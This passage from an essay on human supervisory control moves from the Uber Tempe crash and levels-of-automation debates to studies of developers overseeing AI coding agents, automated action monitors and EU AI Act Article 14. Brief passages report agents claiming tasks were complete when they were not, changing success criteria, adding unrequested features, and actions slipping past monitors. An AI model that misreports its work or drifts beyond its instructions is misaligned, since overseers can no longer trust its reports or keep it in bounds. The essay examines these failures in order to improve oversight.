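A real case is a better test of the two descriptions than an invented one. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crossing. The car was a modified Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system and an employee in the driver's seat. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was travelling at 45 miles an hour.

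The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact and tracked her until the end, but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, avoiding it would have taken harder braking than the designers allowed. The design also ruled out emergency braking to reduce the force of a crash and relied on the operator to intervene. The operator was looking down towards her phone until about one second before the impact, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

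The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. A rough calculation supports this. At 45 miles an hour, or 20 metres a second, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 30 metres before braking, and hard braking at 7 metres per second squared takes another 29 metres. A driver who saw the pedestrian at least three seconds before impact would therefore have had room to stop. The road had street lighting, but a person might still have noticed her later than the sensors did.

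Uber was working towards a car without a driver, which would make the system Level 4 by design. But the operator had to watch the road constantly and act without being asked, as in Level 2, and she was also "on the loop". The Level 4 label leaves out her duties, while the Level 2 label gets them right but would suggest that she was an ordinary driver with some help from the car.

The five functions bring more people into view:

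| Function | Who was responsible | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Uber's managers | They did not adequately assess the risks of the tests |
| Teaching | Uber's developers | The software could not deal properly with a person crossing mid-block |
| Monitoring | The operator, and those who supervised her | She was distracted, and Uber's oversight of operators was ineffective |
| Intervening | Mainly the operator | She reacted too late, and the system could not brake in her place |
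| Learning | Uber's managers and developers | They had no adequate way to deal with operators' growing complacency |

Uber had also disabled Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, without fully replacing them, so the car was missing a safeguard before the trip that night began. Uber had stopped sending a second operator in each car as well. If Uber had listed the operator's functions beforehand, it might have noticed that it was making monitoring harder while relying on it more.

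Sheridan's list might have exposed these problems before the accident, but the investigation doesn't show that it would have. Sorting causes into five functions is easy in hindsight, and the NTSB found them without the list. Its statement of probable cause starts with the operator's failure to monitor, then names Uber's inadequate risk assessment, oversight of operators and handling of complacency as contributing factors. It also cites the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's weak oversight of the tests, which don't fit easily into any of the five functions.

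A label could have helped too, if Uber had applied it to the operator's job. People already knew a lot about how poorly drivers monitor a car that steers itself. In later comments to the US road-safety regulator, the NTSB warned that attention to Levels 3 to 5 should not obscure the lessons from cars already on the road. It had investigated four crashes between May 2016 and March 2019 in which cars were in "partial automation" mode, three of them fatal. If Uber's managers had thought of the operator as a Level 2 driver on an unusually long and boring drive, they would have known where to look for advice.

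### Objections to levels

Before the Tempe crash, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense (DoD), reviewed many DoD-funded studies of levels of autonomy. Its 2012 report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, calls such levels "not particularly helpful to the autonomy design process". The task force made this criticism even though it wanted the armed forces to use more autonomy.

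Its two main objections were that levels make designers focus on the computer instead of on how the computer and its operator work together, and that they wrongly imply a vehicle can operate at one level for a whole mission. An uncrewed aircraft may take off automatically, search an area with frequent help and then fly home alone after losing its radio link. A single number for the whole flight would average out these differences.

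The task force proposed replacing the levels with three views of a system. The first shows how people at different ranks share cognitive work with the computer, the second shows how this division changes during the mission, and the third shows the trade-offs in the design. These views resemble the grid of functions and operating modes that Sheridan and Hennessy drew up in 1984, though the military version puts more emphasis on rank. Both are hard for a purchasing officer to write into a contract as a requirement.

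Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues object that autonomy levels and lists of functions both start by dividing the work between the person and the machine. Their approach, coactive design, starts with interdependence, meaning how the two rely on each other while they work. For each small task, the designer asks who can do it, who could help, and what they would have to know about each other. The machine then needs to let the person see what it is doing, predict what it will do next, and direct it.

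Suppose an undersea robot can measure the distance to a valve accurately but often mistakes a shadow for the handle. The operator can recognise the handle but is bad at judging distance on a screen. They could split the task of turning the valve, with the operator marking the handle on the picture and the robot working out how to reach it. A level 5 system, in which the robot picks a handle and asks for approval, makes less use of the operator's ability to recognise the handle.

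This is a good objection to treating automation as a quantity that moves from the person to the machine. More automation can give a person more control. For example, anti-lock brakes release and reapply the brakes faster than any driver could, so the driver can keep steering. But the objection is weaker against Sheridan than against the levels, because Sheridan and Verplank distinguished sharing control, where the person and computer work on a task at the same time, from trading it, where one hands the task to the other. The five functions still give a designer little help with sharing, because they are mainly a list of the person's jobs.

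Wilson and colleagues criticize the phrase "human in the loop". They think that companies and writers use it to make a system sound safe without saying what the person does, and they call this "humanwashing", after greenwashing. The phrase is misleading partly because "loop" has two meanings. Someone kept in the loop at the office gets information but usually doesn't have to do anything, so a person can be in the loop in that sense without influencing a control loop.

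A review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies of people working with AI found that, on average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. It did worse in decision tasks but better in tasks that involved creating something. When the AI alone was better than the person alone, adding the person made the result worse than the AI's alone. The studies mostly measured performance, and a supervisor may be there for rare disasters or for accountability, so the findings don't show that human oversight always does harm. But the phrase "human in the loop" is not evidence of better decisions.

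Wilson and colleagues go further and say that decision systems, such as software that helps a hospital decide which patients to see first, have no loop because the decision doesn't routinely feed back to the sources of the information. They accept that Sheridan's robots do have a loop. I think their claim about decision systems is too sweeping, because a hospital can find out what happened to its patients and change how it uses the software. But many organisations never do this, so their systems don't meet the strict definition of supervisory control. If we described such a system using the five functions, we would see that learning was missing, which we could miss if we only labelled it "human in the loop".

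### Comparison and rules

Labels remain in use despite these objections because they serve some purposes that a profile serves badly. A law can allow drivers to read a newspaper in a Level 3 car under certain conditions and forbid it in a Level 2 car. An insurer can compare claims by level across thousands of cars. Both tasks would be much harder with a separate page of notes on every model. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's AI agents by risk, cites SAE's levels as an example of a scale that regulation and industry can build on. It adopts Feng and colleagues' levels and calls for stricter controls at higher levels.

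A shared autonomy label is useful even if it is crude, provided that people use it for the same purpose. It causes problems when a company treats it as a measurement. ARC's rule that more autonomy needs stricter controls is sensible on average, but the clerk with 400 approvals an hour and a clerk who had ten minutes to check each payment would both count as approvers, at Level 4.

Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue "autonomy certificates" setting the highest level at which an agent may operate. Each certificate would apply only to a particular set of tools and a particular environment, and a change to either could require a new one. This is a good safeguard against the update problem, but it also shows that no one can rely on the level without knowing which tools and environment it covers.

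### Do levels predict performance?

A stronger defence is that a level predicts how people will perform. Kaber, Onal and Endsley tested this in 2000 with a simulated remote-controlled robot that handled nuclear material. Participants worked with different levels of automation, which sometimes failed, and they then had to recover. While the automation worked, participants with more of it generally performed better and found the work less demanding. When it failed, people did better if they had been more involved in running the robot.

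The levels came from a taxonomy that Mica Endsley and David Kaber had tested in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). The taxonomy divides a task into four functions (monitoring, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out) and ranks ten ways of sharing them between a person and a computer. If each function can go to the person, the computer or both, there are $3^4 = 81$ possible arrangements, so the ranking includes about one in eight.

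The results of their 1999 experiment also didn't rise or fall consistently with the level of automation. In normal conditions, people benefited most from having the computer carry out the chosen action, but this also hurt them most when the automation failed. When the person and computer generated options together, they did worse than either did alone. A designer would have learned more from knowing which function was automated than from knowing its rank on the scale.

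In 2014, Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments. They used the four functions of the 2000 model to place each system on a single scale, the degree of automation. A system ranked higher if it automated a later function or automated the same function more fully. As the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved and, less clearly, workload fell. But people understood the situation less well, and they performed worse when the automation failed.

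Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. It is the best evidence that a single number can be useful, and designers can use it to anticipate the harm automation might cause. But that harm was most likely to appear when automation went from analysing information to selecting an action. If that boundary matters most, designers need to know which side of it a system is on, which the label "medium automation" doesn't specify.

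Other researchers doubt that the effect is so general. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning studied professional operators in a realistic nuclear power plant simulator and did not find the expected trade-off between performance in normal operation and performance during failures. These operators have years of training and work in teams, with procedures and many displays, while most of the earlier experiments used students and simplified tasks. Operators in a real control room may well have ways to recover that are missing from laboratory tasks.

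Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues replied that this study had failed to find an effect of the degree of automation but had not properly tested the lumberjack effect, which concerns what happens when automation that people have come to depend on suddenly fails. If the automation doesn't fail, or people expect it to, then finding no large drop in performance isn't very informative. The reply seems fair about what the experiment can disprove, but it doesn't make the 18 earlier experiments more representative of work in a power plant.

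The two sides had already argued about levels in a special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, the issue opened with a paper by Kaber on the assumptions behind such frameworks, and also covered whether research methods were keeping up with the machines. Jamieson and Skraaning were willing to consider giving up levels altogether. Endsley argued that the level of automation is an important choice in any design, and Wickens argued that distinguishing stages from levels is a useful way to organise research. Kaber, who had helped create one of the taxonomies, wanted models that could predict performance in more detail.

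Sheridan also contributed a comment. He had reason to support both sides, since he had helped write the 1978 scale as well as the five functions. The two are compatible if designers use the scale only for its original purpose, as a reminder that there are many possibilities between a person doing everything and a computer doing everything.

### What the functions can't measure

Replacing autonomy labels with Sheridan's five functions would mean losing a useful number. The functions have no scale, so an analyst can say that a supervisor monitors, but not that one supervisor monitors twice as much as another. They also have no agreed measure, since the 1984 and 2012 definitions classify a change of set point differently. Nor do they provide a threshold at which the work becomes too much for one person.

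An analyst could easily fix part of this by recording, for each function, how long the work takes and how long the person has. The farmer needs five minutes to read the plan and has about five hours, so she uses less than 2 per cent of the time available. If the ship's officer needs 12 seconds on average to judge a proposed turn and has 20, he uses 60 per cent.

Sixty per cent is only an average, and some decisions will take longer. Suppose his times follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of five seconds. The chance that he needs more than 20 seconds is then about 5.5 per cent, or one turn in 18. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often the computer proposes a bad turn and what happens if it makes one. The company would have to find these figures by experiment and decide how much risk to accept, because it can't get either answer from the five functions or the number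 6.

The experiments on levels varied the automation and measured the people using it, so they don't show which description is better. To test that directly, researchers could give one group of designers a system's level and another group a profile of its supervisor's functions, with the same time to study them. Each group would predict how busy the supervisors would be and which faults they would miss, and the researchers would compare these predictions with what real supervisors did. A third group should get the four ratings from the 2000 model, which might be nearly as informative as the profile and much quicker to fill in.

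## Supervising AI agents

Sheridan developed the five functions for machines such as autopilots and robot arms, which follow methods that people worked out in advance. A user can ask an AI agent in ordinary English to "make the search page load faster" and leave it to choose which files to read, what to change and how to test the result. Much of the evidence on how people supervise agents comes from programmers, who adopted them early and whose work leaves detailed records.

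### Nineteen developers and seven stages

In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) started with Sheridan's five functions and revised them to fit what they saw. They watched 19 developers, with 3 to 26 years of experience, each work for about 40 minutes on a task from their own projects. The tasks ranged from adding sound effects to a game to fixing bugs in trading software. The developers used their usual agents and thought aloud as they worked. Each then spent about half an hour drawing a diagram of how they supervise their agents.

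The researchers built a draft framework from the first eight sessions and compared it with each of the other eleven, removing one stage and adding one loop along the way. They ended up with seven stages:

| Stage | What the developer does | Nearest of Sheridan's functions |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Writes down goals, limits and success criteria for the agent | Planning and initial teaching |
| Monitor | Follows the agent's reasoning, commands and file changes | Monitoring |
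| Wait | Leaves the agent running and does something else | None |
| Review | Inspects and tests the finished work | Monitoring |
| Teach | Prompts the agent again to correct the work | Teaching after an intervention |
| Manual fix | Corrects the work by hand | Intervening |
| Update assets | Records lessons in files for later tasks | Learning |

A task goes from planning to monitoring or waiting, and then to review. If the developer finds a problem, they either teach the agent, which then restarts work, or fix the code by hand and review it again. Updating assets is optional and leads into the next plan.

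### What happened to the original functions

An operator who wanted SUPERMAN's arm to remove a nut had to decide on a plan, then record positions and set forces. With a coding agent, the written plan is usually also the instruction. One developer told Park and colleagues that "the planning itself was the teaching".

Planning and teaching have become one stage of work, but they can still fail separately, so an analyst needs both terms to explain what went wrong. Suppose a developer asks an agent to delete inactive accounts. She means accounts that nobody has used for five years, but the agent deletes every account without a login this month. Her plan was fine, but her instruction was vague, and she needs to write more precisely. If she had specified one month, the instruction would have been clear, but the plan would have been bad because it lost all the customers who only shop at Christmas.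 To avoid that mistake, she would need to know her customers better.

Sheridan included checking the result in monitoring, whereas the developers treated review as a separate stage. A separate stage makes sense for code, which doesn't change while someone reviews it and can usually be discarded before anyone relies on it. A pilot, however, has to check the altitude during a descent. Late review is also unsuitable for an agent that emails customers or deletes records, because someone has to catch mistakes before the agent acts.

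The new framework splits intervening into teaching and manual fixing, both of which normally follow review. Developers sometimes stop an agent mid-task and replan, but the framework includes this only as a path from monitoring back to planning. Supervising an agent that controls something dangerous would require more emphasis on stopping, since someone has to design the stop, test it and practise using it.

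The framework's change to learning is more doubtful. Developers record preferences, constraints and past mistakes in files that the agent reads before later tasks. In the 1984 definition, though, learning changes the supervisor's own mental model, so writing instructions for the agent is closer to teaching. A developer could keep adding rules to such a file while understanding the code less and less. The people in the study presumably learned too, but the framework has no stage for this. The gap is serious because Shen and Tamkin found that developers learned less about a new library when they had an AI assistant.

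### What developers discuss on Reddit

Park and colleagues then applied the framework to discussions on Reddit. They started with 41,757 posts from May to August 2026 in three developer communities. An AI model removed irrelevant posts and marked passages that matched any of the seven stages. The researchers manually checked the threads with the most marked passages and kept 102, which contained 12,912 comments.

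A random sample of 30 of these threads yielded 1,114 quotations about supervision. A third of them (366) concerned review, 230 concerned updating assets and 204 concerned planning. Only 73 concerned monitoring, and 40 concerned manual fixes. These figures measure what people write about, which may differ from how they spend their time, because uneventful monitoring gives them little reason to start a discussion.

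Much of the work developers described was keeping agents to the original intention. Agents added features nobody had asked for, or changed the success criteria as they went. Working code could still be repetitive or hard to maintain. Some developers therefore put a lot of effort into the plan, listing what the agent must not do, which files it may change and which test must pass before the work counts as finished. Others had one AI model write the plan and another criticise it.

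Developers also distinguished written guidance from hooks, which are code that runs automatically at set points. An agent may lose track of a written rule among thousands of other words, while a hook that runs a test after every edit will run whether or not the model treats the rule as relevant. The hook closes a control loop, as a thermostat does. But it can check only what someone has expressed as a test, so a rule such as "keep the code easy to read" usually has to remain written guidance.

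Some developers deliberately kept part of the work for themselves. One periodically rewrote a risky function without the agent so that they would still understand how the system fitted together. This is much like having a plant operator run part of the process by hand for an hour each week.

### How far to trust the seven stages

The researchers explained Sheridan's framework to the developers before asking them to draw their own. They said the developers needn't follow it, but Park and colleagues acknowledge that it may still have influenced the diagrams. The similarities between the two frameworks are therefore weak evidence for Sheridan's. The differences are more convincing, because the developers separated review from monitoring even after seeing a diagram that combined them.

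The loop from learning back to planning can take weeks, so 40-minute sessions also show little of it. The researchers had to rely instead on what developers remembered about other projects.

The Reddit threads illustrate the framework but can't really test it. Park and colleagues chose threads that contained many passages fitting the seven stages, so discussions of activities outside those stages were less likely to be included. Ranking threads by the number of passages also favours long ones, and the chosen threads averaged 127 comments each.

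The emphasis on planning may come partly from the study's design, since every participant had to bring a task with a clearly defined goal. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) summarises work by Tang and colleagues, who analysed 11,579 logged sessions and found that developers rarely specified a task fully at the start and refined their requests as they went along. The emphasis may reflect how experienced developers handle well-defined tasks, or what they recommend to others, while ordinary work relies more on repeated correction.

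### How often people approve and interrupt

Logs avoid the problem of people behaving differently when observed. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected logs of almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish them. A turn is one request and the agent's response. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5 per cent of turns, and in another 45.7 per cent they corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure.

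Objections after the agent had responded were thus about ten times as common as interruptions, which supports Park and colleagues' decision to separate review from monitoring. People may still have been watching while the agent worked. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives the median turn in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, as about 45 seconds, so many users may have let the agent finish before objecting.

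Anthropic also compared Claude Code users by experience. Claude Code asks for approval before each action by default, but users can switch on automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, and those with 750 did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for users with around ten sessions.

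Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but by monitoring and intervening rather than approving each action. That is plausible, but the interruption rate measures only part of what they do. Suppose each turn contains 20 actions. A user who approves them individually makes 20 decisions per turn, while one who approves automatically and interrupts 9 per cent of turns intervenes about once in 220 actions. The second user may be choosing those moments very well or missing most of the errors. To tell which, Anthropic would need to know how many harmful or mistaken actions went ahead under each arrangement.

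The experienced users may also have been different from the start. The comparison includes only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Anthropic also sells these agents and uses the results to argue against rules that require a person to approve every action. Independent data would be welcome, though Anthropic's interest in the results doesn't make the figures wrong.

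There is still a good argument against constant approval. The software developer Simon Willison is probably right that people asked to click "OK" every few steps will get tired of it and stop protecting themselves, as happened to the clerk with 400 payments an hour. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, reports that users approve 93 per cent of permission requests, but the rate alone doesn't show carelessness. If 7 requests in 100 are bad, users could reach that rate through perfect supervision, by refusing exactly those 7, or through supervision that is worse than useless, by refusing 7 harmless requests and approving the 7 bad ones.

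Agents can also stop on their own. In Anthropic's data, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer the user a choice of approaches (35 per cent of stops). Baumann and colleagues found that agents rarely ask. Both findings could be right, since an agent that asked in 6 per cent of turns would ask rarely but still more often than the users in their study interrupted. The two studies also cover different users and products, although Claude Code accounts for about 69 per cent of the SWE-chat data.

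SWE-chat gives some reason to worry about light supervision. In 41 per cent of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99 per cent of the code that the developer saved to the project. Developers kept a larger share of the agent's code in these sessions than in those where they wrote some of the code themselves, but the agent's code introduced about 3.8 times as many security vulnerabilities per line as code written by people. Developers may have kept more because the code suited them better or because they examined it less. The vulnerability figures fit the second explanation, but they come from an automatic scanner, and the kinds of project may also have differed.

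### Oversight before the agent acts

If people can't check every action an agent takes, they can put more work into what happens before and after it acts. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea into a philosophical account. It distinguishes reactive oversight, in which a person responds to what an agent does, from anticipatory oversight, in which the person sets the conditions under which the agent will act. It treats both as necessary but shifts much of the emphasis from monitoring to planning, teaching and learning.

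The main example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence. It declines a student's request for a meeting because the slot is taken, then declines another because the student gave short notice. Each refusal is reasonable, and the research leader would have found nothing wrong with any single message. By the end of the week, however, most of the refusals have gone to students, and she considers supervising students one of her main duties.

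Baum and colleagues would have her write a "normative agenda" with four kinds of content. For this agent, it might include:

- a purpose, such as keeping her collaborations running smoothly;
- limits on authority, such as never sending out unpublished manuscripts;
- considerations to weigh, such as the importance of seeing students soon;
- conditions for handing a decision back to her, such as three refusals to students in a week.

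She then inspects what the agent did, looking for patterns as well as individual mistakes, and revises the agenda. Baum and colleagues call this process a spiral and expect it to repeat on several timescales, from checks within a session to a broad revision when her job changes. The spiral is close to Sheridan's nested loops. The main addition is that some errors exist only in the pattern of the agent's actions, so she has to use the long loop to detect them as well as to learn from them.

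The agenda also helps establish who must answer for a failure. If she never mentioned students, the failure came from her specification and she should answer for it. If she did and the agent ignored her, the company that supplied it is responsible. Baum and colleagues argue that she may owe people an explanation even when she did everything properly, because she had the opportunity to take precautions. They distinguish this duty to explain from blame, which she can escape by justifying or excusing what happened.

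A busy person with one agent can do some monitoring, so the claim that continuous review would defeat the purpose of having an agent goes slightly too far. Watching takes much less time than approving, and often less than doing the work. If the agent handles 40 messages an hour and its user can skim each in ten seconds, monitoring takes less than seven minutes an hour and the agent never has to wait for her. She would still probably miss the pattern of refusals, so the case for periodic inspection holds.

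### Was there ever a clear ground truth?

Baum and colleagues also write that Sheridan's framework "was built for cyberphysical systems with clear ground truth", meaning computer-controlled physical systems in which the facts are settled. If they are right, the five functions may not suit an agent whose work is a matter of judgement.

The claim is partly correct about the state of the machine. An aircraft has a definite altitude, and an altimeter can measure it. But much of a supervisor's work comes from not knowing the state. The reactor operator, for example, had to find out whether her thermometer was accurate. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a control room light went out when the system signaled a valve to close. The operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, but it was stuck open and losing coolant.

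The claim is much weaker for deciding what counts as a good result. One reason Sheridan and Hennessy gave for leaving unusual situations to people is that good outcomes are hard to quantify. The pipeline supervisor had no correct answer to look up when she chose between her plans.

Some agent work also has a clearer ground truth than much industrial work, since a program either passes a test or doesn't. The important difference is that an agent often does a job and also writes the report on it, whereas a thermometer works independently of the controller that opens the valve. Baum and colleagues cite a study in which agents reported that they had completed tasks when the state of the system showed otherwise. A supervisor therefore needs evidence from a source other than the agent, such as a test that the agent can't edit.

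### Thirty thousand agents

Anthropic said on 17 September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its main internal platform in August (CNA, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*). Fan-out formulas are not much use at this scale, because people no longer deal with agents one at a time.

Software does most of the monitoring. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an automatic monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out. In August it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked roughly 21,000, or about one in 47,000. Another system examines the records afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further automatic review. About 50 of these reach a person.

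The company delegates the work because there are too many decisions for people to check. Even at one second each, checking a billion decisions would take about 278,000 hours, or a month's work for more than 1,700 people. At half an hour each, carefully reading the records of the 50 cases escalated each week would take 25 hours.

The low rate of blocking doesn't show how well the monitor works. If it catches 95 per cent of the actions it should block, and blocks nothing else, about 1,100 got past it in August. If it catches half, about 21,000 did. The company could estimate the share it catches by planting forbidden actions and counting how many the monitor stops. Willison notes that in a test of this kind, Claude Code's automatic approval mode would have failed to prevent the action in 11 per cent of cases. He still prefers this mode to asking people to approve everything.

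A monitor is also less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the agents. Some of the developers on Reddit had models from different companies check one another's work for this reason. The advantage depends on whether the models err independently, and models trained on similar text may make some of the same mistakes.

Delegated monitoring fits Sheridan's account fairly well, with the monitor as another computer layer between the supervisor and the controlled process. Supervisors plan what the monitor should look for, teach it by setting rules and thresholds, and learn from the cases it sends them. They also have to monitor the monitor. Reading only the 50 cases it ranks highest won't show them what it missed. A random sample of unflagged records would help them find common errors. For an error that occurs once in 100,000 records, a sample of 50 a week would find one about every 38 years,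 so planting known errors in the records is a better test.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A coding agent working on a web game wouldn't normally fall into this category. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and its fourth paragraph lists what those people must be able to do. The provisions correspond roughly to Sheridan's functions:

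| Provision | What the person must be able to do | Function |
|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(a) | Understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for anomalies | Learning and monitoring |
| 14(4)(b) | Stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much | Monitoring |
| 14(4)(c) | Interpret its output correctly | Monitoring, including diagnosis |
| 14(4)(d) | Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Planning and intervening |
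| 14(4)(e) | Interrupt it so that it stops in a safe state | Intervening |

The list concentrates on monitoring and intervening and includes nothing about teaching. That omission is understandable for a system that gives a hospital or an employer one recommendation at a time, but the instructions given to an agent may determine more of the outcome than anything the person does later. Other articles cover part of the gap. Article 26, for example, requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to competent people.

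Baum and colleagues argue that their approach is compatible with Article 14. They link inspecting an agent's record to 14(4)(a). They link the powers to override and stop the agent to revising its agenda and setting technical limits on what it can do. Their link between a well-expressed agenda and 14(4)(c) is less convincing, because writing clear instructions is different from interpreting the output. They think current agents probably can't support this kind of oversight properly, and that companies should postpone high-risk uses until agents can. They leave open whether going ahead would break the law, since the measures Article 14 requires depend on the risk, the context and the degree of autonomy.

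Two of the provisions are harder to satisfy with an agent than with a system that only gives advice. Nobody can reverse an email after the recipient has read it. If someone stops an agent after it has moved 6,000 of 10,000 customer records to a new database, the records are split between two places. To make the stop safe, the designer has to let the agent finish or undo the current batch before it stops.

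Most high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 14 now applies from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to those in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as machinery.

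### Supervisors or teammates

Some researchers would describe the relationship between people and AI agents as teamwork. In 2004 Gary Klein, David Woods and colleagues set out ten challenges for making automation a "team player". They wanted people and machines to be able to predict and direct one another and maintain the shared understanding required for joint work.

AI agents make this description more attractive than it was for autopilots. Sheridan and Hennessy's comparison with managing staff failed partly because an automatic controller couldn't question a foolish order. An agent can point out that an instruction contradicts an earlier one, suggest alternatives and criticise the user's plan. Some of the developers Park and colleagues studied revised their plans with an AI model several times before starting work. Anthropic describes the autonomy of an agent in use as "co-constructed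 by the model, the user, and the product". The agent's questions and objections are easy to overlook in a diagram that shows only commands going down and reports coming up.

The usual reply is that authority remains unequal. The user can stop the agent, discard its work or replace it, and the agent has no such power over the user. The user or a company is also responsible for any harm the work causes. In *Human-Centered AI* (2022), the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that describing AI as a teammate obscures this responsibility, and that designers would do better to think of it as a powerful tool under human control. Baum and colleagues add that a manager can rely on an employee's professional training and check their understanding in conversation, but that neither is reliable with an agent.

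People and agents can work as a team even when their authority is unequal, just as a captain and first officer are a crew although the captain can overrule the first officer. A person can be both an agent's teammate and its supervisor if "team" refers to how the work gets done and "supervisor" to who makes the final decision. The idea of a team is more useful for designing the conversation, including when an agent should ask a question or raise an objection, while supervisory control is more useful for designing permissions, logs and how to stop the agent.

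Treating an agent as a colleague and supervising it can lead to different designs when the person says nothing. Between colleagues working closely together, silence after "I'll delete the old files, then" may reasonably count as agreement. But a developer in Park and colleagues' study said he sometimes watched YouTube while his agent worked. An agent that took his silence for consent could delete the files before he had read the message.
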